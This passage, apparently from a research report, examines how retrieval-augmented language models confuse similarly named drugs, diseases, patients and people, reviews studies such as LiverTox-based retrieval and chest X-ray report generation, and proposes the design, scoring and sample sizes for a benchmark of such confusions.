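ISMP also advises prescribers to write both the brand name and the generic name, and to state what the drug is for, which helps because it doesn't depend on spelling. *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors* studied alerts based on this idea. The ordering software warns a prescriber if the patient has no listed condition that the drug treats. To find mix-ups that the alerts had stopped, the researchers looked for prescribers who abandoned an order and, within five minutes, ordered a drug with a similar name for the same patient. They counted a case only if two clinicians also found no plausible reason for the first drug.

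Checking what a drug treats can't separate citalopram from escitalopram, a pair on the ISMP list, because both treat depression. The maximum daily dose is 40 mg for citalopram and 20 mg for escitalopram. Suppose software splits a citalopram leaflet into passages, and one of them reads only "the maximum dose is 40 mg a day". A search about escitalopram could easily return that passage, and the model might then give double the correct maximum while citing a genuine leaflet. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

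Models have confused drug names even without retrieving documents. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT's performance in providing treatment recommendations for pediatric diseases*, an early version of ChatGPT wrote "amoxicillin (Strattera)". Amoxicillin is an antibiotic, and Strattera is a brand of atomoxetine, which treats attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The researchers classed this as a mistranslated name.

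### What the ending of a name suggests

The ending of a drug's name often indicates its class, as "-cillin" does for penicillin-type antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how far ten language models rely on such endings. For each of 653 real drugs, such as ampicillin, they invented a name with the same ending, such as "dimicillin". As a control, they made up words with no real part, such as "dimiglimto". The models chose a definition for each name from four options, including "non-existent drug", and answered an open question about whether the drug worked for some condition.

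In the open questions, OLMo-3-7B treated the invented drugs as real in 39% of its replies and Qwen2.5-7B in 36%. Meditron3-7B, a version of Qwen with extra medical training, did so in 71%, but it often accepted the control words too, so the endings don't explain all of that figure. In the multiple-choice test, the larger models (Llama 3.1 70B and the Gemini models) were more likely than the 7B models to choose the definition that the ending implied.

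To find out what a model relies on for a real drug, Mo and colleagues compared the probability *p* of the expected answer for different versions of the name:

ending score = (*p* for invented stem with real ending − *p* for all invented) / (*p* for real name − *p* for all invented)

A score near 1 means that the ending alone has about as much effect as the whole name. In the multiple-choice test, the ending was the main influence on OLMo for 120 of the 653 drugs and on Qwen for 206. OLMo also relied more on endings for drugs that appeared less often in its training text. The correlation was weak (−0.21), but it suggests that rare drugs, like obscure namesakes, are at greater risk of being confused.

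Antazoline, an antihistamine, had an ending score of 2.27 with OLMo in the open questions. OLMo described it as a drug that narrows blood vessels, which is how naphazoline works. Its answer also included a warning that follows from that mechanism, that antazoline was generally not recommended for people with high blood pressure. The shared ending may not be the only cause of the confusion, because some eye drops contain both drugs. OLMo also credited seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, with trial results from other drugs whose names end in "-ciclib". It did not mix up minocycline or zolpidem with other drugs in this way, and it identified both mainly by their full names.

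Annotators then checked 70 replies that had accepted an invented drug as real. In 55 of them (79%), they could trace at least some of the claims to real drugs, often because the model had mistaken the invented name for another name of a real drug. All 70 replies were already wrong, so 79% is not the rate of conflation in ordinary answers about drugs.

Meditron chose the definition implied by the name's ending for 42 of 70 invented drug names. Only two of its explanations mentioned the ending, so readers would get little warning. Asking models to reason before answering made them more cautious, but they also rejected a few more real drugs.

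*Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which models tend to guess a Chinese drug's ingredients from its name. Giving the models information about the ingredients raised their accuracy at verifying them from about 50% to 82%. Mo and colleagues gave their models no documents, but a clear page about the right drug would probably have prevented many of those models' errors too. However, a model may fill gaps in the retrieved passages with what it knows about drugs with similar names.

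### Searching only one drug's page

One safeguard is to keep other drugs out of the search. *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury* (Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with LiverTox, a US government reference on drugs that damage the liver. The researchers divided its 1,343 drug entries into 8,759 passages. When the software recognises a drug name in a question, it searches only that drug's entry. It then ranks the passages by how close their embeddings are to the question's, with a bonus for those about the right drug and those from the more useful sections, and gives the top five to the model.

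Three liver specialists rated answers to 25 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o averaged 4.58 for accuracy with the system and 3.64 without documents. The specialists found no hallucinations in the 100 answers that four models wrote with the system, but several in the answers that GPT-4o wrote without it. For example, without the system, GPT-4o rated phenytoin "D" for how likely it is to cause liver injury, but LiverTox rates it "A". GPT-4o could have given another drug's rating or guessed badly, and the letter doesn't show which because many drugs share each rating.

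These results don't isolate the effect of restricting the search to one drug, because Rao and colleagues compared the full system only with GPT-4o without retrieval. The whole gain might come from having LiverTox's text. The bonus for passages about the right drug presumably changes nothing once the search is limited to one entry, because every passage would receive it.

The questions also used only the generic names of well-documented drugs. Brand names and misspellings are harder. As with the filter for company filings, one wrong match would make every passage about the wrong drug. Lu, McConeghy and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*, found misspellings in nursing-home data, such as "Zorfan" for Zofran. In a test on 2,000 names, GPT-4o detected misspellings less well than a small model trained for the task (F1 scores of 0.72 and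 0.86), but on 200 names from real records, GPT-4o did better on most measures.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) isolates the effect of filtering by changing only the filter. It runs 160 questions on the same 1,035 passages without a filter, with a filter for the right guideline, and with a filter for the right guideline and section. The filter is based on how each question was written, so the design measures the benefit of a filter that is always right.

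### Diseases, subtypes and groups of patients

Diseases can share a name, an abbreviation or symptoms. Diabetes mellitus and diabetes insipidus both cause thirst and frequent urination, but the first is a disorder of blood sugar and the second of water balance. In a doctor's note, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. Subtypes are even harder to tell apart because documents often use the general name for all of them. Everyone with type 1 diabetes needs insulin, while many people with type 2 don't, so an AI that retrieves a passage without its heading could give either group the wrong advice.

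*Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from real search products. The researchers put health questions to Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, including whether to get a double mastectomy for cancer. The answer said that many patients choose one for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the possibility of the cancer returning. According to the page it cited, the operation prevents no more cancer than less invasive surgery does, except in high-risk patients with certain genetic mutations. Because the answer left this out, a reader is likely to assume that the benefit for high-risk patients applies to everyone.

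The answer left out a condition rather than combining two descriptions, so this isn't quite entity conflation. A closer example comes from searches about "trans male" patients, where systems defined the term correctly but then gave information about trans patients who had been assigned male at birth. A trans male reader could end up with advice meant for people with different bodies. Wong and colleagues present these as individual cases, which don't show how common such answers are.

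Their statistics measure how often answers mention that a diagnosis is disputed, not how often they mix up two diseases. For 13 disputed diagnoses, Google and Perplexity always mentioned the dispute when the search was just the name of the condition. When the search asked for its symptoms, Google mentioned the dispute in 56% of cases and Perplexity in 69%. The wording of a question can therefore determine which qualifications an answer includes.

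Models can also mistake a person for a disease. Many syndromes are named after people. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2026) introduces AMBENCH, a test with more than 12,000 real human names that are each one letter away from the name of a syndrome, bacterium, mineral, place or organisation. The test puts each name into two-sentence texts that would make sense for either a person or the other kind of thing, and asks the model to pick out personal information. The table shows the percentage of names that four models recognised as people.

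| Model | Common first names | Names resembling syndromes | Names resembling bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6 | 97 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3 | 87 | 89 |
| GPT-5 | 97.4 | 82 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 98.1 | 74 | 49 |

The texts are difficult for people too. Shown a sample of the syndrome-like names that models often got wrong, volunteers recognised 79% as people's names, but they also mistook 59% of real syndromes for people.

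The immediate danger is to privacy, because software that removes patients' names from records may leave in a surname that it mistakes for a syndrome. A system that makes this mistake might also report that the patient has the syndrome, but AMBENCH doesn't test for that. It tests whether a model recognises what kind of thing a name refers to, using short texts that don't require the model to combine documents.

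### Findings from another patient's X-ray

Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, measured how often one patient's facts end up in another's report. Given a chest X-ray, their software finds the three most similar X-rays from other patients in a collection and puts the reports on them in the prompt as examples. LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model that takes images and text as input, then writes a report on the new X-ray.

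The test covered 100 X-rays, and the examples never came from the same patient. Separate software labelled 14 conditions in every report. A finding counted as an error from retrieval if it appeared in LLaVA's report and at least one of the examples, but not in the radiologist's report on that X-ray. The researchers also tried examples they had chosen to show the wrong conditions.

| Reports in the prompt | Reports with any unsupported finding | Reports with an unsupported finding that was also in the examples | Accuracy of the conditions named (F1, 0 to 1) |
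|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Three from similar X-rays | 80% | 76% | 0.40 |
| Three chosen to mismatch | 98% | 98% | 0.04 |

Some of the matches could be coincidences, since three full reports mention many conditions. To estimate how many, Idoko and colleagues took the reports LLaVA wrote without examples and compared them with the examples it would have received. Only 18% of these reports contained an unsupported finding that matched one in the examples, so chance explains at most a small part of the 76%.

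The copied text is even stronger evidence. Of the reports written with similar examples, 95% contained at least eight consecutive words that came from an example and were absent from the radiologist's report. Some of these phrases describe another patient's body or treatment, such as "right breast is absent" or the exact position of a catheter.

The errors often began with the search. Two chest X-rays can look alike because of the patient's build or the way the image was taken, even if only one shows disease. For 24 of the 28 X-rays without any of the labelled conditions, the search returned at least one example with a condition. The error rate was still 84% in the quarter of cases with the closest matches. In a simulation, keeping only examples with roughly the right conditions removed 61% of the misleading findings and none of the useful ones. But that filter requires knowing the patient's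 conditions in advance. When the researchers took the conditions from LLaVA's own first report instead, the filter also removed most of the useful findings.

This pilot study used a weak model from 2023 that missed most of the findings in every condition, and the 100 X-rays came from only 27 patients. A model that reads X-rays well may copy less. The examples also doubled LLaVA's accuracy, so removing them would lose that gain.

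### Keeping the search inside one record

Most systems that summarise records are meant to use only the patient's own notes. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) explains that a full record is often too long for one prompt, so software first searches for the relevant notes. If that search covers the whole hospital's records, a question about one person's heart failure could return other patients' notes on the same condition. Clinical notes often say just "the patient", so the model may have no way to detect that a note is about someone else.

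The usual safeguard is to search only notes with the right patient identifier, so another patient's note can be retrieved only if someone has filed it in the wrong record. *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (2026) did this with 71,289 passages from 200 patients, and *CLI-RAG* (2025) also restricts searches by visit date. Restricting searches to one patient's record can't prevent errors within that record, such as attributing a mother's breast cancer in the family history to her daughter.

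Software has to apply the restriction before it searches. If it first retrieves the best passages from everyone's records and then removes those with the wrong identifier, there may be nothing left. *CHSR-RRF* (2026) shows this with school materials. Filtering by curriculum before the search reduced the share of results from the wrong part of the curriculum from 76% to 17%. Applying the same filter after the search scored zero on every retrieval measure.

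An AI agent also needs the right identifier, because a hospital may identify a patient by a medical record number while its database uses a different internal number. *GRASP* (2026) includes instructions for AI agents to look up the internal number first. It warns against mistakes such as using the record number directly or removing its letters to make it look like an internal number. A request with either number would usually fail, but the shortened number could belong to another patient.

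Restricting a search to one patient's records is sound in principle, but tests that apply this restriction from the start can't show how often it prevents a mix-up. *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* assumes the patient's identity is known and does not evaluate searches across patients. General studies of medical summaries don't measure this either. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* counted inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions in summaries of 100 visits, but it compared each summary with the note from that visit and had no category for facts from another patient.

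In *Unlocking Electronic Health Records*, Thio, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested MediGRAF, a system with more opportunity to mix up patients. It stores the records of ten patients as a knowledge graph. For a question such as "What did the radiology reports show for patient 10461137?", a model writes a database query that contains the identifier. The system also searches all the free-text notes by embedding. Users can filter by patient in the interface, but the paper doesn't say that the embedding search always uses the identifier. The system puts both sets of results into one prompt for GPT-4o.

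Thio and colleagues report 100% accuracy and recall on 131 simpler questions, compared with accuracies of 80% and 52% on the two difficulty levels when the system used only the database query. Adding another patient's facts to an answer would lower precision but not recall, and they didn't calculate precision for the combined system because its answers were free text.

Two doctors rated another ten answers to complex questions and judged none unsafe. They counted an answer as unsafe if it included a medication that wasn't in the record, so they might have caught one that came from another patient. But if 26% of all such answers were unsafe, a sample of ten would contain none about 5% of the time. The study didn't count how often the model mixed up patients, and it reports that the model sometimes had trouble tracing a sentence back to its source once everything was in one prompt.

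## What should a test of similar-entity confusion contain?

A good test needs pairs of entities that are easy to confuse, documents whose subjects the testers already know, and the same questions repeated under several conditions. It also needs pairs of documents about the same entity, because otherwise a system that assumes every document is about a different entity could get a perfect score. No published test appears to have all of these features, so the design below combines parts of several, using Senators Felix Grundy and Joseph R. Grundy as the running example.

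### Web People Search

The Web People Search campaigns, which began in 2007, were the first shared tests on namesakes. In the first campaign, described in *The SemEval-2007 WePS Evaluation* (Artiles, Gonzalo and Sekine, 2007), sixteen teams received about 100 web pages for each of 30 names and had to sort each name's pages into groups, one for each person.

Human annotators sorted the same pages and found an average of 46 people per name, ranging from one for Dekang Lin to 91 for William Dickson. The organisers had expected far fewer. Names from Wikipedia averaged 23 people in the practice data but 57 in the test, although the organisers had picked both sets in much the same way. A name's frequency in the population is a poor guide to how many people will appear in the search results, because one famous person can fill them. Testers therefore have to count the people who share each name in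 their own documents.

The organisers scored the groups on purity and inverse purity. Purity is the share of pages that are about the person with the most pages in their group, so false merges lower it. Inverse purity is the share of pages that are in the group with the most pages about the same person, so false splits lower it.

| System | Purity | Inverse purity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
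| Best team | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Every page in its own group | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| All pages in one group | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The trivial strategy of putting every page in its own group, with no analysis, beat nine of the sixteen teams because many people had only one page. Any new test should include strategies like this for comparison.

Artiles and colleagues also published a score that gave more weight to inverse purity. They reasoned that a searcher can easily discard a few wrong pages but must work hard to collect the right ones from many groups. That made sense for a list of pages, but in a written answer false merges are usually the worse error.

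The 2009 campaign added a second task, extracting 18 kinds of facts about each person, and the 2010 campaign combined the two tasks. Artiles, in *Web People Search (WePS)*, warned that a system might extract the facts on each page correctly but still conflate entities by merging the profiles of different people.

### Choosing the pairs

A test with 460 pairs, a number explained below, should cover all three ways entities get mixed up: identical names, similar names and a shared context. The two entities in each pair should be the same kind of thing, and the same question should have a different answer for each, as with the two senators. No other entity in the documents should share either answer, so that a wrong date can be traced to the entity it belongs to.

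Testers also need proof that the two entities are different. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) provides many suitable cases among its 755,540 pairs of records, which come from sanctions lists, company registers and lists of politicians. Professional analysts judged two thirds of the pairs. One pair is two men with the same name on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. Rule-based software gave them a match score of 0.98, close to the maximum, but they have different identity numbers and different fathers. Testers can use identity numbers to establish whether two records describe the same person, then remove the numbers from the documents the model receives.

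How to sample the pairs depends on the purpose. To estimate how often users encounter the error, testers should draw names at random from real searches. To compare systems, they can pick hard cases, but the scores will then overstate how common the error is. For InteractComp, Deng and colleagues tried each question on three models and revised it if at least two answered correctly without asking the user anything. The benchmark's low scores partly reflect this selection.

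The test should have a second set of 460 questions, each with two documents that describe the same entity differently, such as George Washington as a farmer and as president. These questions test whether a system wrongly treats one entity as two. Pairing each shared name with a similar entity whose name is unique, as Ning and colleagues did with paper titles, helps separate the effect of the name from the difficulty of the subject.

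People should check every question, especially if a model wrote it. For *DRBENCHER*, Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian (2026) generated 354 questions that describe an entity without naming it and then ask for a calculation about it. Expert annotators rejected 86, including 24 with an ambiguous description. The question writer also mixed up entities. One question described the Nufenen Pass as sharing a boundary with the Uri Alps, but it is the Lepontine Alps, where the pass lies, that share this boundary.

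### Writing the questions and deciding what counts as correct

Each pair gets two questions. "When did Senator Grundy of Tennessee serve?" refers only to Felix Grundy, while "When did Senator Grundy serve?" could refer to either man. The first question uses "of Tennessee" instead of "Felix" so that the model has to work out which document fits and can't just match the first name.

The correct response depends on the question, the documents and whether a user is there to reply. Testers should write down the correct response for each case before running the test.

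| Question | Documents supplied | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies Felix | Both senators' | Answer with Felix's dates only |
| Identifies Felix | Joseph's only | Abstain, and explain that the documents concern another Grundy |
| Ambiguous | Both senators', no user to reply | List both, with full names |
| Ambiguous | Both senators', user can reply | Ask which one, or list both |
| Ambiguous | One senator's only | Answer for that senator, with his full name |

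In the fourth row, either asking or giving a list is fine for a history question. If the question is what medication a patient takes, only asking should count as correct, since a list would reveal another patient's treatment. If there is no user to reply, the system should abstain, as Kassis's tool MIMEO does.

The prompt should tell the model whether it can ask clarifying questions. The test should also count needless questions as errors, or a system could score well by asking every time.

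### Five conditions

Running both questions under five conditions gives ten answers per pair, or 4,600 in total. The second set adds 460 more.

| Condition | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Felix's document alone | Whether the model can find the answer when nothing competes with it |
| Joseph's document alone | Whether the model notices that it has only the namesake's document |
| Both documents | Whether the model keeps the two men apart |
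| One document about one man, four about the other | Whether the better-documented man displaces the other |
| Live search | How the whole system performs |

Testers should vary which document comes first, because position can affect which facts a model uses. Felix should have the four documents in half the pairs and Joseph in the other half, with the more famous entity on each side equally often. The prompts should be about equally long, which requires adding a few documents about unrelated people in the "both" condition. For live search, testers need to save every passage the model received, since the same search may return different passages the next day. A run without documents, like the probes in Scientist QA, would show which facts the model can give from training alone.

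Comparing a system's errors under different conditions shows where they come from. Suppose a test asks about one entity, such as a senator from Tennessee, in each of 460 similar pairs. In this invented example, the system gets 9 questions wrong when given only the right document, 23 when given the documents for both entities, and 69 with live search. The 14 extra errors with both documents come from the writing stage, because retrieval played no part.

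The saved passages help explain the 69 errors in live search. Suppose the right document was missing in 46 cases and present in 23. The model might have failed in those 46 cases even with the right document, so testers can add it to each prompt and run the model again. If 40 answers become correct, retrieval caused those 40 errors, and the other 6 cases also have a writing problem. For the 23 cases where the document was present, testers can replace its passages with the full text. If this corrects an answer, the original error probably occurred because the software had cut off the name.

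*DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a simpler comparison of this kind. Half of its 3,600 questions contain a shared name, such as *Heat*, the title of several films. GPT-5, searching a copy of Wikipedia, found on average 71% of the correct answers when the question had no shared name and 48% when it had one. In 71% of its failures, at least some of the answer was missing from the documents it had retrieved. It left out an answer that was in those documents in only 12% of failures. Having the model clarify the name before searching raised the 48% by 13 points, which also suggests a retrieval problem. However, the two halves contain different questions, so shared names may not explain the whole gap in scores.

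### The scoring sheet

Each kind of error needs its own count, measured against the answers in which it could have occurred.

| Error | Example | Share of which answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | "Senator Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and from 1929 to 1930" | Those with documents about both men |
| Swapped | "Felix Grundy served from 1929 to 1930" | Those with Joseph's document |
| Omitted | "Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838", with no mention of Joseph | Ambiguous questions with both documents |
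| Needlessly split | "One George Washington was a farmer and another was president" | Those with two documents about one entity |
| Needless question or refusal | "Which Grundy do you mean?" after a question about Tennessee's senator | Those where the model could have answered |

One answer can contain several types of error. Given three people with the same name, for example, a model might merge two and omit the third. Adding the counts of each type of error into a single score would hide the trade-offs between them, since a system can avoid all merging errors by refusing every question.

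The sheet should also record whether the model identified the right entity, separately from whether it gave the right fact. In *DRBENCHER*, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the right entity 86% of the time but gave the right final answer only 20% of the time, mostly because it used wrong figures for the right entity. Someone who saw only the 20% might wrongly blame entity confusion for these errors.

Software can do a first round of marking from a list of facts and their owners, but rare errors make its false alarms important. Suppose the true rate of merged answers is 5%, and the software catches 80% of them but also flags 2% of the good answers. It then flags

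0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 5.9%

of all answers. That is close to the true rate, but only by luck, and about a third of the flagged answers are fine. People should therefore read every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which system wrote them.

### How many questions are enough?

If the true error rate is *p* and testers want a 95% margin of error of *m*, they need roughly

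*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

questions. With *p* at 5% and *m* at two percentage points, this gives 456, which is why the test has about 460 pairs. Halving the margin to one point would take four times as many. The margin applies to each condition separately, and also to each kind of entity. If the 460 pairs are split equally between people, companies, drugs and places, the margin for each group is about four points.

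A test needs many questions to show that errors are rare, even if it finds none. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 independent questions is (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰. At a rate of 3%, that chance is almost 5%, so a perfect score on 100 questions can't rule out a rate near 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 questions without an error. For a rate below one in a thousand, which a hospital might reasonably want, it takes about 3,000.

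These sums assume that the questions are independent. Four questions about each of 115 pairs also make 460, but a model that confuses two people once will probably do so again. If the correlation between answers about the same pair is 0.5, the 460 questions are worth only

460 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 184

independent ones, and the margin grows from two points to about three. Running the same question four times has the same drawback. It is better to spend the budget on more pairs.

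Comparing two good systems takes more questions than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 5% and 3%, testers would need about 1,500 questions for each system. Giving both systems the same questions reduces that number if they tend to fail on the same ones.

### Tests for search agents

Deng and colleagues wrote the InteractComp questions for search agents, which are models that decide for themselves what to search for and when to stop. The correct answer to one question is Hornussen, a Swiss team sport that resembles the more popular baseball. The question includes only features that the two sports share, such as players taking turns to hit a fast projectile. Only the simulated user had the details that would distinguish them, such as Hornussen's plastic puck.

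The researchers also varied what the models could use. GPT-5's results show how much this matters.

| What GPT-5 could use | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 7.6 |
| Search | 9.5 |
| Questions to the user | 25.2 |
| Search and questions to the user | 13.7 |
| The missing details, supplied from the start | 67.9 |

Search barely helped, because the question left out the details that separate the two sports and the search results didn't show which one was meant. GPT-5 did worse when it could both search and ask than when it could only ask, perhaps because it searched when it should have asked. Two commercial products, Doubao Deep Search (10.0%) and OpenAI's Deep Research (6.7%), did no better.

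Similar scores can have different causes. GPT-5 answered after asking little or nothing in 70.5% of its failures. In 87.8% of its failures, Claude Sonnet 4 had asked and searched but still chose the wrong candidate.

In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 211 mostly Chinese tasks, with ambiguities that can also arise partway through a search. Only 38% of these ambiguities concern which entity is meant. The others involve versions, ranking criteria or false statements in the question. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro scored highest at 43.1%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 40.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 39.8%. With so few tasks, each score has a margin of error of nearly seven points, so this order could easily be due to chance. The effect of ambiguity is much clearer, since Gemini scored 81.0% on questions without it.

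Nine models passed an average of 93.4% of the ambiguous steps when they searched and then asked the user, compared with 56.5% when they guessed after little searching and 51.9% when they guessed after a lot of searching. Tao and colleagues suggest that a model that keeps searching has often detected several candidates but fails to ask about them. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of asking, because the models chose when to ask and the simulated user always had a useful clue. Unlike most tests of this kind, this one also penalises needless questions.

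### What existing tests leave out

Few tests cover private individuals. The first Web People Search campaign is still one of the better ones for this, because a third of its test names came from the US census and its pages came from the open web. But the annotators excluded about 15% of the pages from scoring, often because a page had too little information to show whom it was about. Those are the pages a system is most likely to assign to the wrong person. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), which tests four people-search services on 119 queries, relies on public web pages to check results and acknowledges that this may disadvantage people with little online presence. Testers could instead write documents about invented people, which would protect privacy and ensure that no model had seen the facts in training. But invented documents can't be used to test live search and are probably tidier than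 real ones.

Most tests of written answers, including AmbigDocs and WhoQA, rely on Wikipedia, where each article has one clear subject. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to avoid relying on Wikipedia. Agents compiled biographies of 198 American politicians and 200 ministers from other countries, and in one condition the researchers blocked every wiki site. Before searching, the agents were given details such as each person's full name, nationality and known offices to help them avoid namesakes. The researchers checked the biographies claim by claim, partly to screen out facts about the wrong person. However, their precision score combines these mix-ups with other false claims, and the study covered only people who had held public office.

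Names in non-Latin scripts are also rare in these tests. In Smith and colleagues' dataset, 3.8% of the pairs compare a name in the Latin alphabet with one in another script. Language models had particular trouble with these pairs, but this hardly affects GPT-4o's overall F1 score of 99.0%. That score is also only 12 points above the 87.0% that a program would get by calling every pair a match. The task is to match records, so it can't show what a model would write about the people in them.

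Long reports are the largest gap in existing tests. InteractComp's correct answers are one or two words long, but a research agent may write ten pages that describe the right company on page one and its namesake's lawsuit on page eight. Grouping facts by person, as D-FActScore does, would work for such reports if the testers knew which entity each fact was about. They would also need many reports. A report with 200 claims is only one independent test of whether the system chose the right entity, because a wrong choice at the start can make most of those claims wrong.
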